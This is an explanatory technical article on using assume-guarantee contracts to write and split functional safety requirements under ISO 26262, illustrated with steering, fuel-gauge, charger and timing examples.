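# Contract-based safety requirements in automotive systems

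## Safety requirements under ISO 26262 and the idea of a contract

A safety contract for a vehicle component states what the component assumes about its environment and what it guarantees as long as those assumptions hold. A component is any part with a defined interface, such as a program, a circuit board or a mechanical linkage. Its environment is everything outside it that can affect it or that it can affect. Automotive engineers use contracts to break a safety requirement on a whole vehicle function into requirements on the components, many of which other companies build, and to check that the components together meet the original requirement. The requirements follow the scheme of ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles.

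### What ISO 26262 covers

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adapted ISO 26262 from IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electrical and electronic systems. The vocabulary volume of ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018), limits the scope to hazards that arise when safety-related electrical and electronic systems, including their software, malfunction alone or in interaction with one another. Fire and electric shock are covered only if such a malfunction directly causes them. The standard applies to series-production road vehicles, including trucks, buses and motorcycles but not mopeds.

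Ward (2025) explains in *Developments in ISO 26262* that malfunctions have two root causes: random hardware faults, such as a transistor burning out, and systematic defects, such as a programming error present in every copy of the product. Other standards cover other causes of unsafe behaviour. ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality, applies when a camera system misses a pedestrian against a low sun even though nothing is broken and the software is running as designed. The cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434 applies when an attacker sends false braking commands, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers artificial intelligence.

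### From hazard to requirement

Under ISO 26262, engineers first define the item and its boundaries. The item is the system, or group of systems, that provides a vehicle-level function such as steering. Next, they identify situations in which a malfunction of the item could hurt someone, classify these hazardous events, and set a safety goal for each event whose classification requires one. They then derive functional safety requirements from these goals, which describe what the item has to do to meet them without yet fixing the technology. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) covers all of these steps.

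Technical safety requirements come next, together with the system architecture. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 4* includes the allocation of these requirements to hardware and software and a specification of the interface between the two. At the lowest level, Part 5 covers hardware safety requirements, and ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018) covers those for software.

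An electric power steering system, in which a motor adds to the driver's effort, can illustrate the chain. The figures are invented.

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Safety goal | The steering system must not steer the vehicle against the driver's intention. |
| Functional safety requirement | If the measured steering effort is false, the system switches the motor off before the driver loses control. |
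| Technical safety requirement | The system measures the effort twice and cuts power to the motor within 20 milliseconds if the two signals disagree. |
| Hardware safety requirements | Two sensors each deliver their own signal. A switch disconnects the motor within 8 milliseconds of a command. |
| Software safety requirement | The software compares the signals every 5 milliseconds and commands the switch to open after two mismatches in a row. |

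Each safety goal carries an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL. Engineers determine it by rating the hazardous event on three scales: how severe the injuries could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the event could cause them, and how hard it would be for the driver or others to avert the harm. The highest class on all three scales gives ASIL D, the most stringent level. Each step down on any scale lowers the result by one level, through C and B to A. Results below A are classed as QM, for "quality management", which is not an ASIL and means that ordinary quality processes are enough. Unwanted steering at motorway speed would typically rate D, since it can kill, drivers spend much of their time at speed, and few of them could correct it in time.

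An ASIL determines which requirements of the standard apply, and therefore how rigorous the design, reviews and tests have to be. For hardware it also brings numerical targets for random faults, but it is not itself a failure rate. Lower-level requirements inherit the ASIL of the goal they serve, unless engineers lower it by distributing the goal over redundant, independent parts (ASIL decomposition). The level therefore belongs primarily to a requirement, and to a product only in a derived sense. Ward finds that people use the term too readily without its proper context. A supplier who advertises an "ASIL D microcontroller" is claiming what ISO defines as ASIL capability, the ability to meet *assumed* safety requirements at that level, which may not match the requirements of a particular car.

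The standard requires that the requirements on one level together fully implement those on the level above. In the steering example, the timing requirements do this. A lasting disagreement between the signals leads to a command after at most 10 milliseconds, and the switch needs another 8, so the total stays under 20. But suppose that both sensors draw on the same power supply. A dip in the voltage shifts both signals by the same amount, the software finds no mismatch, and the motor turns the wheels in response to an effort that the driver never made. The vehicle has violated its safety goal even though the sensors, the switch and the software have all met their requirements, because no requirement covers the power supply.

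Gaps of this kind are hard to see in a requirements database. Engineers can link each lower requirement to the higher one it serves, and a reviewer can confirm that no link is missing, but the links do not show that the lower requirements are sufficient. Someone has to establish that by reasoning about their content and about conditions that nobody thought to write down.

### Suppliers, reused parts and unstated assumptions

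That reasoning is harder because no single team designs the whole vehicle. A manufacturer buys a steering system from one company, which buys its microcontroller from a second and perhaps its operating system from a third. The engineer who knows why the comparison of two signals works may therefore never meet the engineer who decides how to power the sensors. The standard assumes this division of labour. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2018) has one clause on development distributed among several companies, from supplier selection to safety assessment, and another on specifying and managing safety requirements.

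Many parts are also older than the vehicle. Ward lists components from earlier projects, components that a supplier developed without a particular vehicle in mind, and off-the-shelf software such as Linux that may have no safety pedigree. Before using any of them, engineers have to show that the part can fulfil the safety requirements allocated to it, at the assigned ASIL, and that it fits the architecture, for instance that a fault in one program cannot disturb another. This is harder in newer vehicles. The concept of an item dates from when braking and steering were separate systems, but manufacturers now concentrate functions on a few central computers, so it is less clear where one item ends. In contract terms, the environment of a braking program may now include software unrelated to braking.

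An assumption can cause trouble even when the supplier has documented it. 董 (2026), in *强标重构安全逻辑，车规芯片迎来溯源大考*, relays an example from the functional safety team of the Chinese chip maker Novosense. A chip's safety manual assumes that the surrounding system has an external watchdog, a separate circuit that monitors the chip, but the project relies on an internal one. The chip maker's figures for how well the design copes with faults then no longer hold in that system, even though the chip is unchanged. Driving the finished car is unlikely to expose the problem because, as Xi Wenxia, a chip safety specialist whom 董 also cites, points out, vehicle tests cannot adequately reproduce faults inside a chip.

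Engineers therefore need requirements that include both a guarantee and the conditions under which it holds, so that whoever integrates the part can check each condition.

### The contract and its satisfaction

A contract is a pair (*A*, *G*), where *A* stands for the assumptions and *G* for the guarantee. To make the pair precise, the theory describes everything in terms of behaviours. A component meets its environment at its port variables, which are named quantities such as a voltage or the value of a message. A behaviour is one complete history of those quantities over time. *A* is then the set of all behaviours in which the assumptions hold, and *G* is the set of all behaviours in which the guarantee holds. The component itself, *M*, is also a set: all the behaviours that it makes possible. The component satisfies the contract if

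*A* ∩ *M* ⊆ *G*.

The guarantee must hold in every behaviour that is possible with this component and in which the assumptions hold.

The label on a phone charger is an everyday example of a contract. It gives an input of 100 to 240 volts and an output of 5 volts. The assumption is that the socket supplies a voltage in that range, and the guarantee is that the phone receives 5 volts. There are four kinds of behaviour to consider, because the assumption and the guarantee can each hold or fail.

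| Socket | Output to the phone | Assumption holds | Guarantee holds | Compatible with the contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 230 V | 5 V | yes | yes | yes |
| 230 V | 9 V | yes | no | no |
| 400 V | 9 V | no | no | yes |
| 400 V | 5 V | no | yes | yes |

Only behaviour of the kind in the second row violates the charger's contract. If even one such behaviour is possible, the charger does not satisfy the contract, however many times it has worked before. Successful tests alone therefore cannot establish satisfaction, because the definition covers every possible behaviour and tests sample only some of them.

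In the third row, the charger satisfies the contract even though the phone could be ruined, because the contract requires nothing of the charger once the assumption fails. The fault lies with whoever supplied 400 volts. A designer can therefore make a contract easier to satisfy by assuming more. In the extreme case, no behaviour meets the assumptions, so *A* is empty and every component satisfies the contract, which is then worthless. To show that a vehicle is safe, someone must show that the environment meets the assumptions as well as that the components satisfy their contracts. If the environment does meet them, every behaviour that can actually occur lies in both *A* and *M*, and so in *G*.

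In the steering example, a contract for the comparison software might guarantee a command to open the switch within 10 milliseconds of a lasting false reading, on the assumption that a fault never falsifies both signals in the same way. The earlier software requirement depended on the same assumption, but it was not written down. Once the assumption is explicit, an engineer can trace it to the sensors and then to their shared power supply, and ask which component guarantees it. The contract does not answer that question, and an engineer who overlooks the assumption will leave it out of the contract too. But the contract provides a definite place to record the assumption and a definite test of whether the software meets its guarantee when the assumption holds. Refinement, a relation between contracts, extends that test to whether several component contracts together are enough to satisfy the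 contract at the level above.

This is an engineering theory, unrelated to the economics of contracts, which deals with incentives and information between people or firms. *A Systematic Mapping Study on Contract-based Software Design for Dependable Systems* (Okumus, Ramic and Kugele, 2025), a survey of the engineering literature, excluded papers on economics. A safety contract is also different from a purchase agreement, although a manufacturer may well attach it to one.

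### From program proofs to vehicle safety

The idea of a contract comes from attempts to prove programs correct. In 1969 the British computer scientist Tony Hoare introduced the notation {*P*} *C* {*Q*}, which means that if the precondition *P* holds before the command *C* runs, and the command finishes, then the postcondition *Q* holds afterwards. For a routine that finds the largest number in a list, *P* could be that the list contains at least one number, and *Q* that the result is the largest of them, which leaves the result for an empty list unspecified.

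Bertrand Meyer turned this logic into a way of designing software. From 1986 he described "design by contract" in connection with the programming language Eiffel, using a comparison with business. The caller of a routine must meet the precondition and can then rely on the postcondition. The routine's programmer has to ensure the postcondition only when the precondition holds. Meyer's 1992 article on the method is the most cited work in the collection that Okumus and colleagues examined.

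A steering controller runs for as long as the vehicle is on, rather than returning a result and finishing as a software routine does. Its environment includes voltages and moving parts as well as other programs. Contracts for such components therefore have to describe behaviour over time and cover hardware and mechanics as well as code. The European research project SPEEDS (Speculative and Exploratory Design in Systems Engineering) developed a contract-based approach to engineering whole systems, including the analysis of safety-relevant ones.

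In April 2009, while ISO 26262 was still a committee draft, *Contract Based ISO CD 26262 Safety Analysis* (Damm, Josko and Peikenkamp, 2009) used the SPEEDS approach to build safety cases in line with the draft. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. The paper's safety contracts state which environments are allowed for an item. Their guarantees cover normal operation, reduced operation after a failure, and how failures spread, which can depend on the system's mode. The contracts use formal patterns so that tools can analyse them and assess completeness, meaning whether the component requirements are sufficient to establish the system's safety requirements.

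The first edition of ISO 26262, published in 2011, did not require contracts. Ward describes the standard as a framework for what engineers need to do, which does not necessarily tell them how to do it. Contracts are one possible way to do what the standard requires.

### The edition in force

The second edition, published in December 2018, is still in force in December 2026. ISO reviewed and confirmed its software part in 2024 and lists it as current, though due for revision. The third edition is now a draft international standard. National standards bodies began a twelve-week ballot on ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026) on 14 October 2026, which should end in early January 2027. The hardware part, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 5* (2026), is on the same timetable. In Britain, BSI's *Safety and security of electrical and electronic components in road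 vehicles* lists Parts 7 and 9 as open for public comment since 14 October, and BSI is taking comments on Parts 3 and 12 until 7 December.

According to ISO (2026), a draft needs approval from at least 75 per cent of the voting member bodies, followed by a second vote on a final draft. When work on the third edition was just starting, Ward expected publication in the last quarter of 2027, subject to change. The draft renames Part 3 from "Concept phase" to "Product development at the item level". The new Part 5 still covers specifying hardware safety requirements, and the new Part 8 still covers the interfaces between companies that develop a system together.

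## Writing a safety requirement as a contract

To write a contract, the engineer fixes the boundary of the component, lists its port variables with their units, states the guarantee, states each assumption, and names who must fulfil each assumption. *Conditions of contracts for separating responsibilities in heterogeneous systems* (Westman and Nyberg, 2017) uses a level gauge as its running example. A float in a tank moves a slider along a resistor, which a battery supplies with 5 volts. The slider voltage is proportional to the slider's position, from 0 volts when the tank is empty to 5 volts when it is full. The level meter divides the slider voltage by 5 volts and displays the result.

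| Step | The level meter |
|---|---|
| Boundary | The meter and its display, without the tank, slider or battery |
| Port variables | Slider voltage *v*, in volts above ground; displayed level *l*, as a fraction of a full tank |
| Guarantee | *l* = *f*, where *f* is the actual level in the tank, as a fraction of a full tank |
| Assumption | *f* = *v* / 5 V |
| Who must fulfil it | The teams responsible for the tank, the slider and the battery |

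The boundary comes first because it determines what counts as an assumption. If the battery were part of the meter, the meter's developers would have to ensure the 5 volts.

When the tank is 60 per cent full, the slider voltage is 3.0 volts and the meter displays 3.0 / 5 = 0.6, which is correct. If the battery weakens to 4.5 volts, the slider voltage drops to 2.7 volts and the display to 54 per cent. At 5.5 volts the display would rise to 66 per cent, which is worse because the driver would count on fuel that is not there. The meter satisfies its contract in all three cases, because the contract assumes a 5-volt battery and requires nothing of the meter at other voltages. Once this assumption is written down, the designers can either make someone responsible for holding the battery at 5 volts or add the battery voltage to the meter's port variables and divide by the measured value. With the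 second option, the meter would display 60 per cent in all three cases.

The assumption *f* = *v* / 5 V doesn't specify which parts produce the voltage, so a different kind of sensor would work equally well. This is convenient while the rest of the vehicle is undecided. Later, an engineer can replace this assumption with three separate ones, each with a single owner: the float follows the level, the slider divides the voltage in proportion to its position, and the battery supplies 5 volts.

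It also helps to sort assumptions by purpose. *Using Contract-based Component Specifications for Virtual Integration Testing and Architecture Design* (Damm, Hungar and colleagues, 2011) divides them into strong and weak assumptions. Strong assumptions describe what a component needs to work at all, such as electrical power or a maximum temperature. Weak assumptions describe the environments in which it provides a particular service. The guarantee still applies only when both kinds hold, but whoever assembles the system must also show that another part guarantees each strong assumption, or include it among the strong assumptions of the whole system.

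### Why the guarantee refers to the tank

A safety requirement for the meter has to mention the tank, even though the tank is not part of the meter, because under ISO 26262, engineers define hazards by what someone can observe at the vehicle level. A truck that runs out of fuel while its gauge shows some left may well be such a hazard, but a wrong ratio between two quantities inside the gauge is not. A contract about only the meter's own port variables would be simpler, but it would leave out the fuel. It would guarantee *l* = *v* / 5 V and assume nothing, and a technician could test it on a bench with a voltage source.

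Westman and Nyberg connect this to a general principle of requirements engineering, that requirements should describe a system's surroundings because people build the system to change something there. For software, one established model distinguishes the quantities that sensors monitor, the inputs the program receives, the outputs it writes, and the quantities that actuators control. In a cruise control, these could be the car's speed, the number from the speed sensor, the throttle command, and the throttle position. The requirement relates the speed to the throttle position, neither of which is a variable in the program. The assumptions describe how the sensor turns speed into a number, how the actuator turns a command into a position, and how the rest of the car behaves.

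Earlier contract theories that list a component's ports explicitly could not fully express such a contract. Westman and Nyberg found only one theory that let assumptions constrain variables outside the component, and none that let guarantees do so.

### Free text, sentence patterns and temporal logic

Engineers can write the same guarantee in several languages. Temporal logic, the most formal of those below, extends ordinary logic with operators such as □, which means "at every moment".

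| Language | The meter's guarantee | Cost | What it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text with marked variables | The displayed level **l** shall equal the tank level **f**. | Little more than ordinary writing, but the meaning can stay ambiguous | A tool can check which variables a requirement mentions |
| Fixed sentence patterns | Globally, it is always the case that *l* = *f* holds. | Learning the patterns and choosing the right one | A tool can translate the sentence into logic |
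| Temporal logic | □ (*l* = *f*) | Specialist training | A computer can check proofs about the requirement |

Most companies start with free text. Nyberg, Westman and Gurov, in *Formally Proving Compositionality in Industrial Systems with Informal Specifications*, observe that industrial specifications are mostly in natural language, so their method relies on engineers to judge whether one specification refines another, meaning that anything that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. The method then derives what follows for the whole system from those judgements, and its conclusion is only as reliable as they are. ISO 26262 gives limited help with the wording. *From Natural Language to Semi-Formal Notation Requirements for Automotive Safety* (2015) reports that the standard's rules for writing safety requirements are scattered over several places, which makes mistakes more likely,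 and proposes a template to bring them together.

One compromise is to use sentence patterns, which have fixed wording with gaps to fill in, such as "if *P* holds, then *S* holds after at most *c* time units", and a scope, such as "globally" or "after *Q*". Filipovikj, Nyberg and Rodriguez-Navas tried 17 patterns on 100 requirements from the truck maker Scania in *Reassessing the Pattern-Based Approach for Formalizing Requirements in the Automotive Domain* (2014). About 70 requirements fitted a pattern. Another 24 described data or configuration rather than behaviour, and logic can capture these by other means. The remaining 6 were too complex, ambiguous or incomplete. Only seven of the patterns were needed, and an earlier case study at Bosch, *Automotive behavioral requirements expressed in a specification pattern system* (2011), had a similar distribution.

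These figures show that the patterns can express most such requirements. They do not show that engineers would pick the right pattern, because the researchers did the translation themselves and sometimes had to ask the engineers what a sentence meant. One requirement said that a replacement value, "Not Set", shall be used when the parking brake signal has the status "Error" or "Not Available". The researchers found two patterns that seemed to fit:

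- After an error, the value eventually becomes "Not Set". In logic: AG(error → AF not set).
- After an error, the value is always "Not Set". In logic: AG(error → AG not set).

AG means "always, whatever happens" and AF means "sooner or later, whatever happens". A system that takes ten minutes to switch to "Not Set" meets the AF version, and one that goes back to the real signal once the sensor recovers violates the AG version. Whoever wrote the requirement may well have intended neither result, and using the patterns at least means someone has to ask. Another Scania requirement specified that two parameters, for the left and right tanks, determine the tank size, but the engineer had left out the formula because it seemed trivial.

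Reading patterns appears to be easier than choosing them. Henkel, Hauff and colleagues found in *An Empirical Study of the Intuitive Understanding of a Formal Pattern Language* that people understand the commonly used patterns well. Patterns can also make up a whole contract. In an example from Damm and colleagues, the contract for a braking system assumes that two pedal signals always agree, and guarantees that the brake line changes within 10 milliseconds of a change in either signal.

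Temporal logic can express what a real gauge can achieve. The guarantee *l* = *f* allows no error and no delay, although fuel sloshes and electronics take time. For a truck's fuel display, Palmskog, Nyberg and Gurov (2026), in *Machine-Checked Compositional Specification and Proofs for Embedded Systems*, use a requirement of this form, written here with the meter's variables:

□ ( *l* = *r* → ◇⁻[0, *t*] ( |*f* − *r*| ≤ *m* ) )

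Whenever the display shows a value *r*, the tank level was within *m* of *r* at some moment in the last *t* units of time. For example, if *m* is 3 percentage points and *t* is 2 seconds, a display of 40 per cent means the level was between 37 and 43 per cent at some moment in the last 2 seconds.

Palmskog and colleagues formalized the underlying theory in around 6,000 lines of HOL4, a program that checks proofs. In doing so, they corrected several errors in the earlier theory by Nyberg and colleagues, including one in a proof that had been checked only by hand. They do not expect engineers to use HOL4 directly on large systems, because it requires considerable training.

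Language models could reduce the work of translation. *Beyond Postconditions* (2025) uses them to turn comments and documentation in program code into preconditions and postconditions that existing verification tools can check. *Learning-Infused Formal Reasoning* (2026) outlines a process that combines language models, verification tools and human oversight. But verification tools check a program against a formula, so someone still has to confirm that the formula expresses the intended requirement. A model could translate the parking brake sentence into either formula, and a tool would accept both as valid logic.

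### Components that satisfy every contract

The definition of satisfaction, *A* ∩ *M* ⊆ *G*, has a flaw that no choice of language removes. If a component permits no behaviour, *M* is empty, so *A* ∩ *M* is also empty and is a subset of every *G*. The component therefore satisfies every contract. Nobody can build such a component, but two contradictory equations are enough to model one by accident.

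A component can also cause the problem even when it permits some behaviour. For example, a meter whose input is wired to ground has a model containing the equations *v* = 0 and *l* = 0. Under the assumption *f* = *v* / 5 V, the tank must then be empty, so the display of zero is correct and the meter satisfies its contract. If the meter is connected to a tank that is 60 per cent full, the model of the tank, slider and battery requires *v* = 3 volts, while the model of the meter requires *v* = 0. No behaviour meets both requirements, so the guarantee is never violated, and a tool that checks only for violations would report success. The models do not cover what would happen in a real truck, where a wire might overheat.

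The usual remedy is to divide the port variables into inputs and outputs and require each component to accept every input value. The grounded meter doesn't meet this requirement because it rules out 3 volts. Damm and colleagues apply the same idea to contracts. They call a contract *directed* if its assumptions don't restrict the component's outputs and its guarantee doesn't restrict the inputs. A directed contract always has a non-trivial implementation.

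This works well for software, but physical connections often have no direction. A battery and the device it powers jointly determine the voltage between them, and engineers often model such parts with equations that do not specify an input. Westman and Nyberg therefore propose conditions that do not require directions. *E* is the set of behaviours that the environment permits.

| Responsible | Conditions |
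|---|---|
| Component | *A* ∩ *M* ⊆ *G* and *A* ∩ *G* ⊆ *M* |
| Environment | *E* ⊆ *A* and *E* ∩ *G* ≠ ∅ |

The condition *A* ∩ *G* ⊆ *M* means that the component permits every behaviour in which the assumptions and the guarantee both hold. *E* ∩ *G* ≠ ∅ means that the environment does not make the guarantee impossible. Together, the four conditions ensure that *E* ∩ *M* is non-empty and lies in *G*:

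1. Some behaviour lies in *E* ∩ *G*. It also lies in *A*, because *E* ⊆ *A*, and so in *M*, because *A* ∩ *G* ⊆ *M*. Hence *E* ∩ *M* is not empty.
2. Since *E* ⊆ *A*, every behaviour in *E* ∩ *M* lies in *A* ∩ *M*, and so in *G*.

The proper level meter passes because its equation, *l* = *v* / 5 V, combines with the assumption *f* = *v* / 5 V to give the guarantee *l* = *f*, and the assumption and guarantee together give the meter's equation. The tank, slider and battery produce *f* = *v* / 5 V and do not constrain the display, so they meet the environment's conditions. The grounded meter fails *A* ∩ *G* ⊆ *M* because it excludes the behaviour in which the level is 60 per cent, the voltage is 3 V and the display shows 60 per cent.

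### When a component is better than its guarantee

Under the condition *A* ∩ *G* ⊆ *M*, a component can fail because it is more accurate than it has to be. Suppose that the guarantee allows the display to be off by up to 0.1, a tolerance Westman and Nyberg use in an example, and that a supplier delivers an exact meter. At a level of 0.6 and a voltage of 3 volts, the guarantee permits a display of 0.65, but the exact meter never shows 0.65 at that voltage. This behaviour is in *A* ∩ *G* but not in *M*, so the meter fails the condition. Together, the two conditions on the component amount to *A* ∩ *M* = *A* ∩ *G*, which leaves no room for a stricter design.

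They show that the condition, which they concede might seem too strict, is necessary when a supplier develops a component knowing only the contract and its port variables, without a division into inputs and outputs. If *M* lacks even one behaviour from *A* ∩ *G*, an environment could permit only that behaviour. This environment would meet both of its conditions, yet *E* ∩ *M* would be empty. For the exact meter, it would be an environment that itself forces the display to 0.65.

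No fuel tank does that, because the display is an output and the environment has to accept whatever value the meter gives it. An exact meter is therefore fine. Westman and Nyberg accordingly regard *A* ∩ *G* ⊆ *M* as unnecessary where inputs and outputs are known and the models accept every input. It may also be unnecessary where one company develops both sides and can adjust them until they work together. The stricter condition is still worth imposing on connections between separately developed parts, such as power supplies and mechanical linkages.

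Palmskog and colleagues address the flaw within the contract itself by adding a term called "compatibility" to both the assumption and the guarantee. A component then satisfies the contract only if it shares some behaviour with each environment that the assumption allows.

### How to recognise a bad contract

The last of the five steps reveals assumptions that nobody is responsible for fulfilling. Suppose an engineer writes a contract for the slider, battery and meter as one component, and assumes something about the voltage at the battery's ground terminal. Only the tank is outside the component, and it has no electrical terminals, so nobody can fulfil the assumption. A guarantee about that voltage would also be misplaced, because the terminal is hidden inside the component and is no longer one of its port variables.

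Westman and Nyberg's rule is that assumptions may constrain only the environment's port variables, and guarantees only those of the component or its environment. They prove that the rule does not limit what contracts can express. A contract that breaks it is either impossible to fulfil or mentions a variable that the engineer can remove without changing which components and environments qualify. Checking the rule requires only the variables' names, so a tool can check even free-text contracts if the variables are marked.

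Other defects depend on what the contract means. A contract is *consistent* if some component *M* can meet both *A* ∩ *M* ⊆ *G* and *A* ∩ *G* ⊆ *M*. If the engineer deletes the assumption from the meter's contract but keeps the guarantee *l* = *f*, nothing connects the voltage the meter receives to the tank any more, so every value the meter might display is wrong for some tank level. Only a component with no behaviour would meet the first condition, and it would fail the second, so the contract is inconsistent. An engineer can test for consistency without trying every possible component by taking the behaviours in *A* ∩ *G*, dropping all information about variables other than the component's own ports, and checking whether what remains, combined with the assumptions, still implies the guarantee.

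A contract is *compatible* if some environment can meet the two conditions on environments, which is true exactly when *A* ∩ *G* is not empty. If one assumption puts the battery at 5 volts and another, copied from a different truck, puts it at 9, no behaviour meets both. Engineers can find this contradiction with the compatibility test before anyone builds a meter.

Compatibility means only that a suitable environment could exist. The original contract for the meter is consistent and compatible, but a truck whose battery has dropped to 4.5 volts still violates the condition *E* ⊆ *A*. The integrator has to check this condition for the particular truck, starting with what the battery's contract guarantees.

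## Splitting a contract among components and checking the split

Even if every component of a steering system or fuel gauge has a sound contract, engineers still have to show that the components together satisfy the system's contract. Contract theory lets them do this by comparing sets of behaviours, before any component exists. The comparison relies on saturation, refinement and composition.

### Saturation, refinement and composition

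A contract requires nothing of a component when the assumptions fail. Saturation writes this into the guarantee by adding every behaviour that violates the assumptions. The guarantee *G* becomes

*G* ∪ ¬*A*,

where ¬*A* is the set of all behaviours outside *A*. For the phone charger, the saturated guarantee is that the phone receives 5 volts or the socket supplies a voltage outside the range of 100 to 240. Saturation does not change which components satisfy a contract, but it shortens the test from *A* ∩ *M* ⊆ *G* to *M* ⊆ *G*. The formulas for refinement, composition and the checks on a split all assume saturated contracts.

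A contract (*A*′, *G*′) refines a contract (*A*, *G*) if

*A* ⊆ *A*′ and *G*′ ⊆ *G*.

A refining contract assumes no more than the original contract and guarantees no less. *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, 2023) explains that every component that satisfies the refining contract then satisfies the original, and every environment that suits the original also suits the refining contract. A component built to the refining contract can therefore replace one built to the original.

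Suppose a new charger accepts 100 to 400 volts and delivers 5 volts for inputs up to 240 volts and 6 volts above that. Its contract refines the old one. Delivering 6 volts at an input of 300 volts does not weaken the guarantee, because the old contract's saturated guarantee allows any output at that input.

Composition gives the contract for two components that work together:

*G* = *G*₁ ∩ *G*₂

*A* = (*A*₁ ∩ *A*₂) ∪ ¬(*G*₁ ∩ *G*₂)

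The combined guarantee is that both components keep their contracts. The combined assumption excludes a behaviour only if both components keep their contracts in it and one component's assumptions fail. It therefore omits any assumption that one component already ensures for the other. If a transformer turns 400 volts into the 230 that a charger needs, the charger's owner has to provide only the 400 volts.

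### Two checks on a split

A split is correct if the composition of the parts' contracts refines the contract for the whole. For a whole with the contract (*A*, *G*) and two parts, this amounts to two checks:

1. *A* ∩ *G*₁ ∩ *G*₂ ⊆ *G*. If the assumptions of the whole hold and both parts keep their contracts, the guarantee of the whole holds.
2. *A* ∩ *G*₁ ∩ *G*₂ ⊆ *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂. In the same behaviours, the assumptions of each part hold, because either the assumptions of the whole or the other part ensures them.

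With more parts, the intersections have more terms. Neither formula includes the components themselves. *Contract-Based Design of Embedded Systems Integrating Nominal Behavior and Safety* (Kaiser, Weber and colleagues, 2015) gives a timing example in which a system receives a signal *a* and responds with a signal *c*. Inside the system, a first stage turns *a* into a signal *b*, and a second stage turns *b* into *c*.

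| | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Whole | *a* occurs every 50 ms | *c* follows each *a* after 10 to 14 ms |
| First stage | *a* occurs every 50 ms | *b* follows each *a* after 5 to 8 ms |
| Second stage | *b* occurs every 50 ms, with a jitter of 8 ms | *c* follows each *b* after 5 to 6 ms |

The first check adds the components' response times. The fastest total is 5 + 5 = 10 ms and the slowest is 8 + 6 = 14 ms, so the combined response time is always within the overall limits.

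The second check is whether each stage's assumptions hold. The first stage assumes the same thing about *a* as the whole does. The second stage assumes a jitter of 8 ms, meaning that each *b* comes at most 8 ms after the tick of a steady 50 ms clock. If the arrivals of *a* are the ticks, *b* comes 5 to 8 ms after each one, so the assumption holds. There is some slack, because the delay varies by only 3 ms. But if the second stage tolerated a jitter of only 2 ms, the split would fail this check, although the sum would still be right.

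If the supplier of the second stage can promise only 5 to 7 ms, the slowest response becomes 8 + 7 = 15 ms, with *a* arriving at 0 ms, *b* at 8 ms and *c* at 15 ms. This violates the overall contract even though both stages meet theirs. The engineer could make the split valid again by limiting the first stage to 5 to 7 ms, or could ask whether the vehicle can tolerate a response after 15 ms.

A faster second stage can also cause a failure: if it took 3 to 4 ms, the whole could respond after 8 ms, which is too early. A stage that takes between 5.2 and 5.8 ms refines the contract for the second stage, so the manufacturer can install it without repeating either check. Kaiser and colleagues point out that this can greatly reduce the cost of later changes to systems that need certification. Without contracts for the stages, an engineer would have to analyse their internal behaviour together, and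 the number of combined states generally becomes large.

### Contract structures

A vehicle has more than two levels, and one component may rely on several others. A contract structure records these relationships as a graph. Each node is a requirement on a particular component, and serves as the guarantee in one of that component's contracts. The nodes have two kinds of links:

- A "Fulfills" link leads from a requirement to a higher-level requirement that it helps to implement.
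- An "Assumption of" link leads from a requirement to another requirement whose contract relies on it.

Within a particular vehicle, an assumption of one component is a requirement on another, so the assumption has an owner. These links must not form a cycle. If something inside a component relies on a requirement outside that component, the component's contract must include that requirement as an assumption.

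In one possible structure for the level meter system, the electrical part consists of the battery, slider and meter. The slider's position is *h*, its voltage is *v*, the tank level is *f* and the displayed level is *l*.

| Component | Requirement | Assumes the requirement on | Fulfills the requirement on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole system | *l* = *f* | – | – |
| Tank and float | *h* = *f* | – | – |
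| Electrical part | *l* = *f* | Tank and float | Whole system |
| Battery | The resistor receives 5 V | – | – |
| Slider | *v* = 5 V × *f* | Tank and float, battery | – |
| Meter | *l* = *f* | Slider | Electrical part |

A theorem about contract structures gives the conditions under which the requirements on the parts are sufficient. In words: if every lowest-level component satisfies its contract, and the requirements with "Fulfills" links to a higher requirement together imply it, then every higher-level component satisfies its contract as well. In symbols, the two conditions are:

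- *A*ₖ ∩ *M*ₖ ⊆ *R*ₖ for every lowest-level requirement *R*ₖ, where *M*ₖ is the component and *A*ₖ its assumptions
- *R*₁ ∩ … ∩ *R*ₙ ⊆ *R* for every higher requirement *R*, where *R*₁ to *R*ₙ are the requirements with "Fulfills" links to it

It follows that *A* ∩ *M* ⊆ *R* for every higher requirement *R*, where *M* is the assembled component and *A* its assumptions. The contracts must also follow Westman and Nyberg's rule about which variables a guarantee may mention. The theorem gives a precise meaning to the completeness that ISO 26262 calls for between levels of requirements.

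Applied to the level meter system, the proof starts with the requirements that assume nothing and follows the links:

1. The float follows the level, so *h* = *f*, and the battery supplies 5 volts.
2. The slider divides the battery voltage in proportion to its position, so *v* = 5 V × *h*. Since *h* = *f*, this gives *v* = 5 V × *f*.
3. The meter displays *v* / 5 V, which is now equal to *f*.
4. The requirement on the meter implies the identical requirement on the electrical part, and that implies the one on the whole system.

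All the "Fulfills" links are trivial here because *l* = *f* appears on every level, so the main task is to check the four lowest-level components. The "Fulfills" links matter more in the timing example, because the limit of 10 to 14 ms follows only from both stages' requirements together.

The rule against hidden assumptions matters for the electrical part because its contract would be inconsistent without the link from the tank and float, just as the meter's contract would be without its assumption. Engineers can also use the links to trace the effects of a fault. If the battery weakens to 4.5 volts, they can follow the links from the battery to the slider, the meter and the display requirement on the whole system.

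### Circular reasoning

Suppose two controllers exchange messages, and each one's contract guarantees that it sends valid messages as long as it receives valid ones. Both controllers could send invalid messages from the start without violating their contracts, because neither receives the valid messages it assumes. A reviewer who only checks that each controller's assumption matches the other's guarantee would miss this and accept the split.

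The second check on a split does detect this problem. The saturated guarantees have two kinds of behaviour in common: those in which both controllers send valid messages and those in which neither does. The second kind lies outside the assumptions, so the split fails the check.

One solution is to remove the cycle by having the first controller send a valid default message whenever it receives an invalid one. It would then need no assumption about the second controller, which could safely rely on it.

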